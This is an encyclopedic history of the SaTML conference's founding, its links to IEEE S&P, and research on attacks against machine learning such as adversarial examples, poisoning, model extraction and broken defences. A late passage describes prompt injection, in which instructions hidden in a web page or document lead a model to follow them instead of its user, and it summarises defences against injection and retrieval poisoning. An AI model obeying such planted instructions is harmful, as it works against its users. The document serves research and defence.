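# IEEE S&P and the Founding of the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)

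## Where research on attacks against machine learning appeared before 2023

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which covers the security, privacy and fairness of machine learning, first met in February 2023. The IEEE Computer Society's Technical Community on Security and Privacy (TCSP) oversees both SaTML and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), which dates from 1980 and which researchers still call "Oakland" after the Californian city where it met for decades. By 2023, researchers had been studying attacks on machine learning for more than ten years, and their papers were spread over two sets of conferences with different reviewing habits.

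Computer scientists mostly publish their final results at conferences, whereas in most other sciences a conference talk is a preview of a journal article. The usual argument for this is speed, since a journal can take a year or more over a paper. Researchers submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline, and a program committee (the researchers who review that conference's submissions) accepts or rejects it within a few months. Accepted papers appear in published proceedings and count towards jobs and promotion much as journal articles do in other fields. The choice of conference therefore largely determines who judges a paper and who reads it.

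The main security conferences were S&P, the USENIX Security Symposium, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). All three published work on topics ranging from cryptographic protocols to malware. Machine learning researchers published at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the younger International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which concentrates on neural networks.

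Reviewers at security conferences generally want a paper to define a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They then want it to show either an attack that succeeds under that model, preferably on a system people use, or a defence that holds against an attacker who knows how it works. Reviewers at machine learning conferences look first for a new method or a new insight into learning, supported by theory or by results on standard datasets. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) traced part of this difference to what each field measures. Machine learning researchers have historically measured expected performance, typically accuracy on test data, whereas security researchers want worst-case guarantees because an attacker will choose whichever strategy works best.

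Papernot's overview began as a keynote at AISec, a workshop alongside CCS. It separates the security of machine learning, the subject of this section, from the use of machine learning to solve other security problems. Papernot compared learning systems with ten design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had set out for computer systems in the 1970s, and identified three directions for research: checking models and their inputs before trusting them, auditing them afterwards, and finding formal definitions of security that fit the goals of learning. Almost all learning algorithms assume that the data a model meets in use will resemble its training data, and Papernot traces their insecurity to this assumption, which an attacker has every reason to violate.

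### Four attacks and a privacy defence

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which appeared at ICLR in 2014. For an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ such that $f(x+r)=l$, with every pixel still in its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error with respect to $l$. This worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one set of examples, the altered images look the same as the originals, but the network labels them all as ostriches. Many of the examples also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data. The researchers all worked in machine learning, and they presented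 the examples as "intrinsic blind spots" of neural networks, without describing anyone trying to break into a system.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker slips crafted examples into the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an ICML paper, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a type of classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Their method copies a point from one class, flips its label, and then moves it step by step in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error on held-out data, retraining at each step. On pairs of handwritten digits, a single poisoned point raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The training sets held only 100 images, and the attacker knew all the other training data. They conceded that such knowledge is generally unrealistic, and suggested that a real attacker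 could use similar data instead.

The other two attacks aim to extract information from a model. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) did this using only queries to the model in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, published at S&P in 2017. They trained a second model to distinguish the target's predictions on its training data from its predictions on unfamiliar records. Their targets were classifiers trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon. One dataset held hospital discharge records, where membership alone can be sensitive.

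In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by querying it. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., USENIX Security 2016) demonstrated the attack against two online providers, BigML and Amazon. A logistic regression model computes a weighted sum of its $d$ inputs plus a constant and turns the result into a confidence score. If the service returns that score, each query yields one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ well-chosen queries recover the model. Decision trees required a path-finding method instead. Withholding the scores, the obvious countermeasure, made extraction less efficient but did not prevent it.

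Privacy defences were appearing at the security conferences by then too. At CCS in 2016, Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, showed how to train a neural network so that no single record has much influence on the result. Differential privacy is a formal guarantee: for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $S$, a training algorithm $M$ must satisfy

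$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$, the "privacy budget", means stronger protection. Abadi and colleagues used a version of the guarantee that allows a small extra slack. They capped each record's effect on every training step, added random noise, and tracked the total privacy loss. They reached a single-digit $\varepsilon$ with what they considered a modest drop in model quality. Protection varies widely among single-digit values, because $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7 when $\varepsilon$ is 2 and nearly 3,000 when it is 8.

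### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is one example of work that moved between the machine learning and security communities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) presented it at S&P in 2016 in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They adapted distillation from machine learning, where Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had used it to transfer what a large network has learned into a smaller one. The defensive version keeps both networks the same size and aims to make the second more resilient to adversarial perturbations.

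A classifier's last layer turns raw scores $z_i$, called logits, into probabilities. Distillation adds a "temperature" $T$ to that step:

$$F_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}.$$

A high temperature spreads the probabilities out over the classes, and $T=1$ leaves them unchanged. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, then relabels the training data with that network's probabilities. A badly written 7, for example, might be relabeled from "7" to "60 percent 7, 40 percent 1". The defender then trains a second network on these softer labels at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when using it. Attacks of the time followed gradients, which measure how much the output changes with each pixel. Papernot and colleagues expected small changes to an image to affect the second network's output less.

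The experiments seemed to support this. The team took 100 images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes by changing at most 112 input values, for a total of 900 attempts per network. At a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89 to 0.45 percent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 percent on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients shrank by factors of up to $10^{30}$.

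Carlini and Wagner (2016) released *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* in August, three months after that year's S&P meeting, and published it at S&P in 2017. They explained that a distilled network trained at temperature 100 and run at temperature 1 has logits about a hundred times too large. The total size of the logits averaged 482, compared with 5.8 without distillation. With logits that large, the final layer outputs almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the others, and the gradient becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. Older attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow, even though adversarial examples still existed. Dividing the logits by $T$ was enough to make the attack of Szegedy and colleagues work again.

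Carlini and Wagner's own attacks avoid the problem by working on the logits directly. To push an image $x$ towards a target class $t$, they look for a small change $\delta$ that also drives down

$$f(x+\delta)=\max\bigl(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x+\delta)-Z_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\bigr),$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The expression falls as the target's logit overtakes the rest, and $\kappa$ sets how wide a lead the attacker wants. They built three versions, for three ways of measuring the size of a change, and all three succeeded on 100 percent of the images against distilled networks on both datasets. Distillation did make the attacker work a little harder. By the ordinary Euclidean measure, the average change grew from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The second figure is nearly a doubling, though of a change too small to notice, and Carlini and Wagner judged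 the benefit marginal. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 made no difference to the size of change their attack needed (the correlation was −0.05), although it had been the setting that drove the success rate down in the original experiments.

They also broke the defence with examples made on an unprotected network. With $\kappa$ set to 40, these examples fooled the distilled network nearly every time. This attack doesn't need the protected network's gradients, so it is a problem for any defence that relies on hiding them.

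The exchange was fairly civil. Papernot and colleagues had called their theoretical analysis an initial step, not a definitive argument, and Carlini and Wagner thanked Papernot for discussing the implementation. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Papernot later extended the method to deal with the numerical instabilities. Still, the episode showed that a defence may stop existing attacks yet leave the model vulnerable to others.

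### The dispute moves to machine learning conferences

Many researchers who proposed the next round of defences, this time at ICLR, made a similar mistake. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. They left out two that came with mathematical proofs and one that made a weaker claim. Of the remaining nine, seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. They broke six of these seven completely and one partially, under the threat model set in each original paper. Their paper appeared at ICML a few months later.

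Attackers can get around each kind of bad gradient in a different way. Some defences pass the image through a step with no usable derivative, such as compression. The attacker runs that step normally on the forward pass, then replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the step barely changes the image, the attacker can often treat it as making no change. If a defence randomises its input, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a defence runs a long optimisation loop, which makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of variables that bypass the loop.

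One defence resized and padded images at random, and the paper proposing it dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Its accuracy under attack fell from 32.8 percent to zero. Another defence recoded pixel values in discrete steps and trained the network on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack fell from a reported 80 percent to 30, which was worse than adversarial training alone. Defense-GAN was the only defence partially broken, with the attack succeeding 45 percent of the time. Two defences, both forms of adversarial training, performed as claimed, and the better one kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

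The debate had thus moved between machine learning and security conferences. Machine learning researchers described the phenomenon at ICLR, security researchers proposed and broke a defence at S&P, machine learning researchers proposed more defences at ICLR, and two of the people who had broken distillation broke those at ICML. Athalye and colleagues took the term "gradient masking", the general name for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients, from a 2017 paper by Papernot and others at a security conference, ASIA CCS. They advised ICML readers to state a realistic threat model, make testable claims, and test against an attacker who knows the defence, little of which would have been new to a security reviewer. Papernot made the connection explicit that autumn, treating gradient masking as a breach of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, under which a mechanism's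 safety should not depend on keeping its workings secret.

### How much machine learning the security conferences carried

In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) counted 744 machine learning papers at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022: 236 at CCS, 232 at USENIX Security, 152 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and 124 at S&P. The yearly total rose from 28 to 151 over the decade. The team describes its subject as machine learning security, but it included any paper that trained a model and reported a result for it, so the sample also covers work on password guessing, cookie consent notices and encrypted web traffic. The total is better taken as an upper limit on the number of papers about attacking or defending models at these conferences, and is probably well above the true number.

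The team mainly wanted to find out whether anyone could rerun the work. Two reviewers assessed each paper for its description of the method, its data and its code. The team then tried to run whatever code it could find, allowing up to an hour of repairs and ten hours of training. It counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5 percent of the published figure. The study took about eight person-years.

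About 60 percent of the papers came with no code. Of the 298 that included it, 56 percent had code that would not run. Only 59 had code that ran and reproduced the published result, which is 20 percent of those with code and 8 percent of the full sample. Without the time limits, a specialist could have made some of the failed programs work, so 8 percent is a low estimate. It is harder to excuse the missing code, or the 267 papers that did not describe their models' settings at all.

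USENIX Security introduced a committee in 2020 to check authors' code and data. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the availability of code across the four conferences after that date (p = 0.068), but this is a weak test because the other three had no such committee during the period. Among the USENIX papers, code that had been submitted for checking worked more often than code that had not. NeurIPS, by contrast, had already run a public reproducibility challenge. It is unclear whether machine learning researchers shared more code in practice. Athalye and colleagues found complete source code for four of the nine ICLR defences they examined, about the same proportion as at the security conferences, though nine is a small sample.

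### What decided the venue

The researchers' home community and the way they framed the problem are a better guide to where these papers appeared than subject matter. Papers on adversarial examples alone appeared at ICLR, S&P and ICML within five years. Szegedy and colleagues were machine learning researchers describing an odd property of neural networks, and they published at ICLR. The teams behind membership inference and model extraction included security researchers and wrote about attackers probing commercial services, and they published at S&P and USENIX Security. Both distillation papers also fit this pattern.

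Two of the papers were framed around security but appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference. Biggio and colleagues wrote about an "intelligent adversary" and security-sensitive settings in 2012, before any of the other papers were published. Athalye and colleagues, two of whom had just published at S&P, most likely chose ICML because the people they wanted to persuade were there. The differential privacy paper is a mixed case. Its subject, a training algorithm, would have suited ICML, but it was framed around privacy and went to CCS. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote it, had also worked on the original adversarial examples paper, so the two research communities were never completely separate.

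All of this is inference from bylines and proceedings. Authors seldom explain in print why they chose a conference, and there is usually no public record of a paper's earlier rejections from other venues.

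## How SaTML was founded and the reasons given for it

Before SaTML, researchers who studied attacks on machine learning met mainly at workshops, small events that usually last a day and run alongside a large conference. The oldest is AISec at CCS, which began in 2008 and where Papernot gave the 2018 keynote on Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. Its eighteenth edition took place in Taipei (ACM, 2025). S&P has had a workshop on deep learning since 2018. Its two aims are to explore deep learning as a tool for security and to investigate the security and privacy of deep learning itself (Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop, 2023). AISec also covers both, so a talk on poisoning a classifier might follow one on catching phishing emails.

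The machine learning conferences also had workshops, including the Security and Privacy of Machine Learning workshop at ICML in Long Beach in June 2019. According to *SPML19* (2019), authors could submit up to four pages, including work already under review or recently published elsewhere, and there would be no official proceedings. Researchers could discuss their work there, but a workshop paper would have added little to their CVs.

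Papernot, then at Google Brain, chaired the ICLR workshop in April 2020. The organisers had planned to hold it in Addis Ababa but ran it online. The other organisers were Carlini, Carmela Troncoso, Shibani Santurkar and Florian Tramèr, who was lead author on the model extraction paper. In their announcement, ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML* (2020), they complained that much of the work in their own field dealt with mathematically tractable problems that were "hard to translate to the threats that target real-world systems".

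Their main example was the standard way of studying adversarial examples. Researchers usually asked whether a classifier could withstand every change $\delta$ to an image for which

$$\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon,$$

where the left side measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is a fixed limit. The organisers called this a "toy" problem, though one that was still mostly unsolved. Solving it would not make a model secure, because someone trying to get past a malware detector or an ad blocker doesn't have to respect the limit. They asked for work on systems like these, and on defences that use what a deployed system knows about its earlier inputs. They also wanted fairness methods that would work when a model's owner refuses to cooperate. They invited position papers, which argue for a view or a research direction, and offered "a home" to unusual ideas even if the first results were worse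 than those of known techniques. Again, though, papers could run to only four pages and there were no proceedings.

These four workshops were among many. *Related Workshops*, a list from the 2022 trustworthy machine learning workshop TSRML, includes at least eleven, held at seven conferences in security, machine learning, data mining and computer vision.

### From the call to the first meeting

Papernot announced the new conference on 20 May 2022 in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), a call for papers posted to a machine learning mailing list. The program chairs were Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, who had supervised Papernot's doctorate and worked on defensive distillation. Authors had until 1 September to submit and would hear back in mid-November.

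Four days after the call, TCSP held its annual business meeting during S&P. The slides, IEEE TCSP's *2022 TCSP Business Meeting* (2022), present SaTML as a "New TCSP-Sponsored Conference". The agenda includes a vote for TCSP's next vice chair but none on SaTML, and the call had already carried IEEE's name, so TCSP had presumably already agreed to sponsor the conference and was now telling its members.

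TCSP describes its role as oversight and financial co-sponsorship. A financial sponsor normally shares in a conference's surplus or loss, which matters to a first-time conference with uncertain attendance. TCSP also represents its conferences within IEEE, hosts their websites and mailing lists, and can supply software for handling submissions. Its direct subsidies are small, with a 2022 budget of $37,000 that included about $25,000 for student travel and events. Its oversight can be more substantial, at least at S&P, where TCSP meetings had discussed questions such as whether to run parallel sessions and whether to create a steering committee.

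Five other conferences had this backing in 2022:

- S&P itself
- the Computer Security Foundations Symposium (CSF), which is more theoretical
- the European Symposium on Security and Privacy (EuroS&P), since 2016
- SecDev, on secure software development, since 2018
- HOST, on hardware security, also since 2018, with TCSP taking a half share

SaTML took several of its rules from S&P. The fuller call that IEEE posted on TCSP's website invited "systematization of knowledge" (SoK) papers, which organise and assess existing research, and defined them in almost the same words as S&P, which had introduced the category in 2010. SaTML also let reviewers ask for a major revision instead of rejecting a paper, as S&P did. Anyone resubmitting a paper that another conference had rejected had to attach the old reviews and explain what they had changed, which S&P and CCS already required. For submissions,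 however, SaTML used OpenReview, as ICLR does. TCSP could have provided HotCRP, the usual system at security conferences. The chairs may have wanted to give machine learning researchers a familiar system, or may have preferred the software.

The conference met at a hotel in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 8–10 February 2023.

### The founders' reasons

In the call, Papernot wrote that SaTML would study the vulnerabilities of machine learning systems, explore their robustness, and help to develop a "unified, coherent scientific community" working on trustworthy machine learning. Penn State's *Travel*, the description of a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant that paid for 15 graduate students to attend, repeats this aim and calls SaTML the first stand-alone conference of its kind. That claim is reasonable for security, but researchers on fairness had held their own conference, now called ACM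 FAccT, since 2018.

SaTML's call for papers lists eleven topics, including data curation, attacks, defences, forensic analysis, verification, privacy, fairness, accountability, transparency and interpretability. It gives no reason for grouping them, but the organisers of the ICLR workshop had offered one two years earlier. They suggested that many problems in these areas, such as adversarial examples in security, memorised training data in privacy and biased predictions in fairness, are questions about how stable a model is. This doesn't cover every fairness problem, since a lending model that turns down one group of applicants every time is stable but still unfair. A more practical reason to combine the subjects is that a company deploying a model has to deal with all of them at once, and a fix for one can make another worse.

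The first meeting covered this range of topics. The proceedings (IEEE, 2023) open with a session on fairness and close with one on responsible AI, with the attacks and defences in between. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* is about the gap between adversarial machine learning research and practice, and the ICLR organisers had made much the same complaint. Researchers from the AI company Arthur, who presented a paper there, also noticed the mix of topics. In *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (Arthur, 2023), they called the conference the first of its kind and thought it had a practical feel without big technology companies dominating it.

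SaTML also accepted position papers, as the workshop had. They needed at least five pages of body text, and the chairs said they would not avoid controversial issues. Accepted papers of all three types would appear in the formal proceedings, so an argument about where the field should go could now be a full conference publication.

Papernot returned to the theme at the second meeting. Wyllie (2024), in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, reports that Papernot was excited to see a community that had begun to form at workshops and both fields' conferences now have "its own home". Wyllie was one of Papernot's students, so this is a friendly account, but the remark fits what the organisers wrote in 2020.

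McDaniel may have had a conference in mind for longer. In 2018 the NSF chose Penn State to lead the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, with McDaniel in charge, and the plans included "an annual conference". The center later listed a "fragmented understanding of threat space" among the problems it wanted to solve. SaTML may have grown out of the 2018 plans, but this is only a guess.

### Other likely reasons

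The call does not mention overloaded conferences or bad reviews. Both were common complaints in 2022 and may have contributed to SaTML's founding, but this is an inference.

S&P was getting more crowded. The figures below for 2018, 2019 and 2021 come from reports by its program chairs: Parno and Kruegel's *PC Chair Report on the IEEE S&P 2018 Submission & Review Process* (2018), Kruegel and Shacham's *Program Chair Report* (2019), and Oprea and Holz's *Program Committee Chairs Report for the IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2021* (2021). The 2020 figures come from IEEE TCSP's *2020 TCSP Business Meeting* (2020), and the 2022 figures come from the slides that announced SaTML.

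| S&P meeting | Submissions | Papers in the program |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 549 | 63 |
| 2019 | 673 | 84 |
| 2020 | 841 | 104 |
| 2021 | 952 | 115 |
| 2022 | 1,012 | 147 |

Submissions rose by 84 percent in four years, and Oprea and Holz listed machine learning and AI security among the topics that were most popular and those that were growing. A conference that drew some of these papers away would have been welcome.

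But growth in submissions to S&P had slowed by the time SaTML appeared, from 25 percent between the 2019 and 2020 meetings to 13 percent the next year and 6 percent the year after. S&P had also expanded to handle the load. Its program committee grew from about 60 people in 2017 to more than 120 in 2021, and the average member wrote 22 reviews for the 2021 meeting, compared with 24 for 2017. In 2019 it began running two sessions at once, which made room for more talks at an extra cost of about $30,000, according to IEEE TCSP's *2019 TCSP Business Meeting* (2019). Load alone seems a weak explanation for a new conference, and it doesn't explain why the new conference was specialised rather than a second general security conference.

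A shortage of suitable reviewers is more plausible, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. When Parno and Kruegel used software to match papers with reviewers, one annoyed committee member asked whether it had taken their preferences from "a homepage of a machine learning expert". Nanda (2022), in *SaTC*, took notes at a panel of conference organisers on 1 June 2022, twelve days after the SaTML call. Kevin Butler of USENIX Security told the panel that papers combining security and machine learning had seen a "huge uptick" but that few were accepted. Thomas Ristenpart of S&P and Michelle Mazurek of the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium joked that mentioning machine learning in the abstract gets a paper rejected. Ristenpart had co-written the model extraction paper, so he was not speaking as an outsider to the field. However, low acceptance rates do not prove that the reviewing was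 bad, since a fashionable topic also attracts weak papers.

The best figures on reviewers' expertise come from a neighbouring field, computer systems. USENIX (2022) found that 9 percent of the committee for its Annual Technical Conference named machine learning as their main expertise, while 21 percent of submissions were in that area. The organisers recruited more specialists after the deadline. Security conferences may have had a similar gap, but they could have closed it the same way.

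A split audience is the explanation that best fits the founders' own words. Work published at S&P could easily miss the ICLR audience, and vice versa, as the history of gradient masking suggests. Workshops brought the two groups together for a day, but papers at the ICML and ICLR workshops did not count as full publications. SaTML offered both groups a single venue with twelve-page papers, peer review and IEEE proceedings. If the founders had a practical motive beyond those they stated, it was probably to provide such a venue.

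### The case against a separate conference

Few people seem to have argued publicly against SaTML, so the case against it has to be drawn from general remarks about conferences and from what other conferences did instead.

An alternative to founding a new conference was to add a track to an existing one. CCS divided reviewing into tracks for its 2022 meeting, and ACM CCS's *Program Committee* (2022) lists one for machine learning and security under Neil Gong of Duke University. A track lets specialists judge the papers, while authors still publish at an established conference and reach experts on networks, hardware and cryptography. Those experts are useful because an attack on a model often goes through the software around it. But a track at CCS would probably attract few people who normally go to NeurIPS and make little room for work on fairness that doesn't involve an attacker.

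SaTML also risked splitting the audience further by adding one more meeting to attend. The older workshops continued after it began. The extended submission deadline for S&P's 2023 deep learning workshop, for example, fell on the second day of the first SaTML. But workshops take shorter and earlier work, and the same people can attend both.

Prestige was a harder problem. S&P had more than forty years of history, accepted roughly one paper in eight, and was well known to hiring committees. A doctoral student with a strong result had good reason to try S&P or NeurIPS first, which could leave SaTML with papers those conferences had rejected. IEEE's backing helped a little. SaTML could also compete for papers that the older conferences were less keen on. At S&P in 2021, for example, SoK papers received significantly lower reviewer scores than ordinary papers and made up only 7 of the 115 in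 the program. At the June panel, Butler complained about how much of a career depends on getting into a few top venues and welcomed more opportunities to publish. Ristenpart was worried about growth, saying that quality had gone down as the number of papers went up.

Ristenpart described finding 200 people for a committee as very difficult, and a new conference would also need many of the same reviewers. Papernot, for example, was an associate chair at S&P and an area chair at NeurIPS in the year of the first SaTML, according to a speaker biography from June 2023, *Keynote Announcement* (2023). Troncoso, who co-chaired SaTML in 2024, was on S&P's steering committee in 2022.

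A new conference doesn't necessarily create more reviewing, though, because authors usually resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. Parno and Kruegel found that 40 percent of the papers sent to S&P for 2018 had already been submitted to at least one other conference within a year, most often CCS. Each submission requires another three or four reviews. If specialists at SaTML accepted a good paper on its first or second try, they would save their colleagues from reviewing it again. The rule about attaching old reviews might also help, but when Oprea and Holz compared S&P papers with and without earlier reviews, they found no significant difference in scores and said the benefits still needed study.

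Ristenpart expected the field to move to journals eventually, as "the only real way to scale". Mazurek objected that journal reviewers don't discuss papers together, which would be a loss, especially for junior reviewers. McDaniel has since tried both a conference and a journal. UW-Madison Computer Sciences announced in *Patrick McDaniel co-editor of new ACM journal on AI security and privacy* (2025) that he would be an editor-in-chief of *ACM Transactions on AI Security and Privacy*, an open-access journal that will charge authors nothing for its first three years.

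## SaTML's editions since 2023 and its ties with IEEE S&P

After Raleigh, SaTML met in Toronto in April 2024 and in Copenhagen a year later, according to *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)* in the computer science index dblp. IEEE SaTML announced the fourth meeting for Munich in March 2026. The figures below come from the slides IEEE TCSP shows each May at S&P: *2023 TCSP Business Meeting*, *2024 TCSP Business Meeting* and *2025 TCSP Business Meeting*. The S&P attendance figures include people who came for its workshops.

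| Meeting | Submissions | Accepted | Rate | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML 2023, Raleigh | 152 | 40 | 26% | 140 |
| SaTML 2024, Toronto | 158 | 34 | 22% | 163 or 200 |
| SaTML 2025, Copenhagen | – | – | – | – |
| SaTML 2026, Munich | – | – | – | – |
| S&P 2023 | 1,147 | 196 | 17% | 755 |
| S&P 2024 | 1,463 | 261 | 18% | 746 |
| S&P 2025 | 1,740 | 256 | 15% | 669 |

Six weeks after the Toronto meeting, TCSP reported that 200 people had attended. A year later it gave the figure as 163. The first number looks like a round estimate and the second like a final count. TCSP also lowered its attendance figure for S&P 2023, from 768 to 755, so such corrections seem to be routine.

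The 2025 slides date from a month after the Copenhagen meeting but still list only Toronto, so the size of the last two meetings can only be estimated roughly. The 2023 proceedings fit 40 papers into 704 pages. The Copenhagen proceedings, *2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML 2025)* (2025), run to 1,026 pages, or about 58 papers at the same average length. For Munich, SaTML's *Program* lists 21 papers on the first of three days, so a total of around 60 seems plausible. The program numbers its posters from 1 to 123, but these are probably submission numbers with gaps, since three such days would fit only about half as many talks.

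SaTML is still much smaller than S&P. S&P received 316 more submissions in 2024 than in 2023, an increase twice as large as the total number SaTML received. Growth in S&P submissions had slowed to 6 percent before SaTML existed, then was 13, 28 and 19 percent in the next three years. If SaTML drew papers away from S&P, there were too few to show in these totals.

SaTML's small size has some advantages for speakers. SaTML's Toronto edition had nearly five attendees for every accepted paper, while S&P had fewer than three in 2025. S&P's chairs cut talks for 2026 to about five to seven minutes, followed by a poster, because of the cost and size of the venue. On the first day of SaTML in Munich, speakers had about twelve minutes each, all in the same room.

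### Acceptance rates

SaTML accepts a larger share of its submissions than S&P does, but this is weak evidence of which conference publishes better papers, because the rate also depends on who submits. If the Toronto meeting had received another hundred weak papers and rejected them all, SaTML's rate would have dropped from 22 to 13 percent, lower than S&P's in any of these years, with the same papers in the program. Conversely, a conference whose authors submit only when they have a good chance will have a high rate and may still be very good.

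The rate also depends on what the organisers count. Traynor and Ristenpart, S&P's chairs for 2023, reported separate figures in *Program Chairs' Welcome* for new papers and for resubmissions, which were mostly papers sent back for a major revision. Their percentages imply 1,015 new papers and 132 resubmissions. S&P accepted 80 of the new papers, or 8 percent, and 116 of the resubmissions, or 88 percent. The overall rate of 17 percent combines the two groups and counts some papers twice, first as new papers and again as resubmissions. S&P dropped major revisions for 2024, so even its own rates for 2023 and 2024 aren't strictly comparable.

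SaTML receives few enough submissions that a handful of decisions can shift its acceptance rate. The fall from 26 to 22 percent between the first two meetings amounts to about eight papers. Citations, or what later happened to the papers each conference rejected, would be better evidence of quality than acceptance rates.

### What the papers were about

dblp's *SaTML 2023* lists all 40 papers from the first meeting. The table below sorts them by title. "Attack or defence" covers attempts to mislead, corrupt or copy a model, and a model's robustness to altered inputs or data. "Privacy" covers leaking, protecting or deleting data, and "fairness" covers unequal treatment or outcomes. A paper that fits two groups goes with whatever the attack threatens or the method protects, so one on using fairness information to reconstruct people's sensitive attributes counts as privacy. The second column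 applies the same rule to the first day in Munich, using abstracts where a title is unclear.

| Subject | SaTML 2023 | SaTML 2026, first day |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or defence | 17 | 13 |
| Privacy | 13 | 2 |
| Fairness | 3 | 1 |
| Other | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 21 |

Another reader might classify three or four papers in each column differently. Most papers in the "other" group are about explaining what models do or about "recourse", which means telling someone, such as a person refused a loan, what they could change to get a different decision.

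There is not enough evidence to conclude that privacy and fairness were disappearing. Organisers put related papers in the same session, so the privacy papers may have come on the second or third day, and the opening keynote in Munich was about differential privacy. The posts in SaTML's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) show four fairness talks in a row on the last morning in Copenhagen, already more than the three fairness papers in the whole 2023 list.

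The arrival of large language models is easier to see. None of the 2023 titles mentions one, but submissions were due by September 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Wyllie reports that the Toronto meeting included a tutorial on detecting copyrighted documents in the models' training data. On the first day in Munich, six of the 21 papers were about language models or the assistants that companies build with them.

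David Wagner, who had helped to break defensive distillation and the ICLR defences, co-wrote two of the six papers. Both deal with text that a model reads while doing a task. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them instead of its user. Wagner and colleagues trained a filter, called DataFilter, to remove such instructions before the main model sees the text. Because the filter is separate from the model, it also works with commercial models whose internals the defender can't change. They reported that, with the filter, attacks almost never succeeded on several standard tests and the model lost little usefulness.

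The other paper concerns systems that look up documents before answering a question, when an attacker may have planted false passages among them. The defence, RobustRAG, splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. An attacker who can plant only a few passages can spoil only a few of the answers, and for some questions the combined answer provably meets a minimum quality. Researchers had long sought formal guarantees of this kind for images. But here the limit on the attacker is the number of planted passages, which is easier to relate to a real attack than a limit on the size of a change to pixels.

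### The gap between research and practice

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a paper from the first meeting, is a good example of the kind of work SaTML accepted. In it, Giovanni Apruzzese and five colleagues from universities and industry took up the complaint that research on attacks had lost touch with the attacks companies face. They began with three case studies from practice. They argued that real attackers mostly use simple tricks, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against the elaborate attacks in research papers. For example, an attacker who can get a phishing page past a filter by blurring a logo does not need Carlini and Wagner's methods.

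Apruzzese and colleagues then reviewed recent papers on adversarial machine learning from the top security conferences, looking for good trends and blind spots. They asked researchers to describe threats precisely, including the cost to the attacker, to work more with industry, and to make their results reproducible. Their review did not cover ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, so it is better evidence about security researchers' habits than about the field as a whole.

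This was a position paper, and S&P invites only research papers and SoK papers. Apruzzese and colleagues could perhaps have rewritten it as an SoK paper, but they would have had to make the recommendations secondary to the review. At SaTML they could publish an argument, which took up 26 pages in the proceedings, and reach people from both fields.

Others continued the argument in Munich, where four of the 21 first-day papers were SoK or position papers. In one of them, Kevin Kuo, Chhavi Yadav and Virginia Smith interviewed people about federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without handing over their data. They concluded that existing research had largely missed what keeps organisations from using it, including doubts about incentives and trust between partners. Another team interviewed 20 Canadian heads of information security about generative AI. Most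 reviewed new systems before approving them but had very little in place to detect attacks on systems in use.

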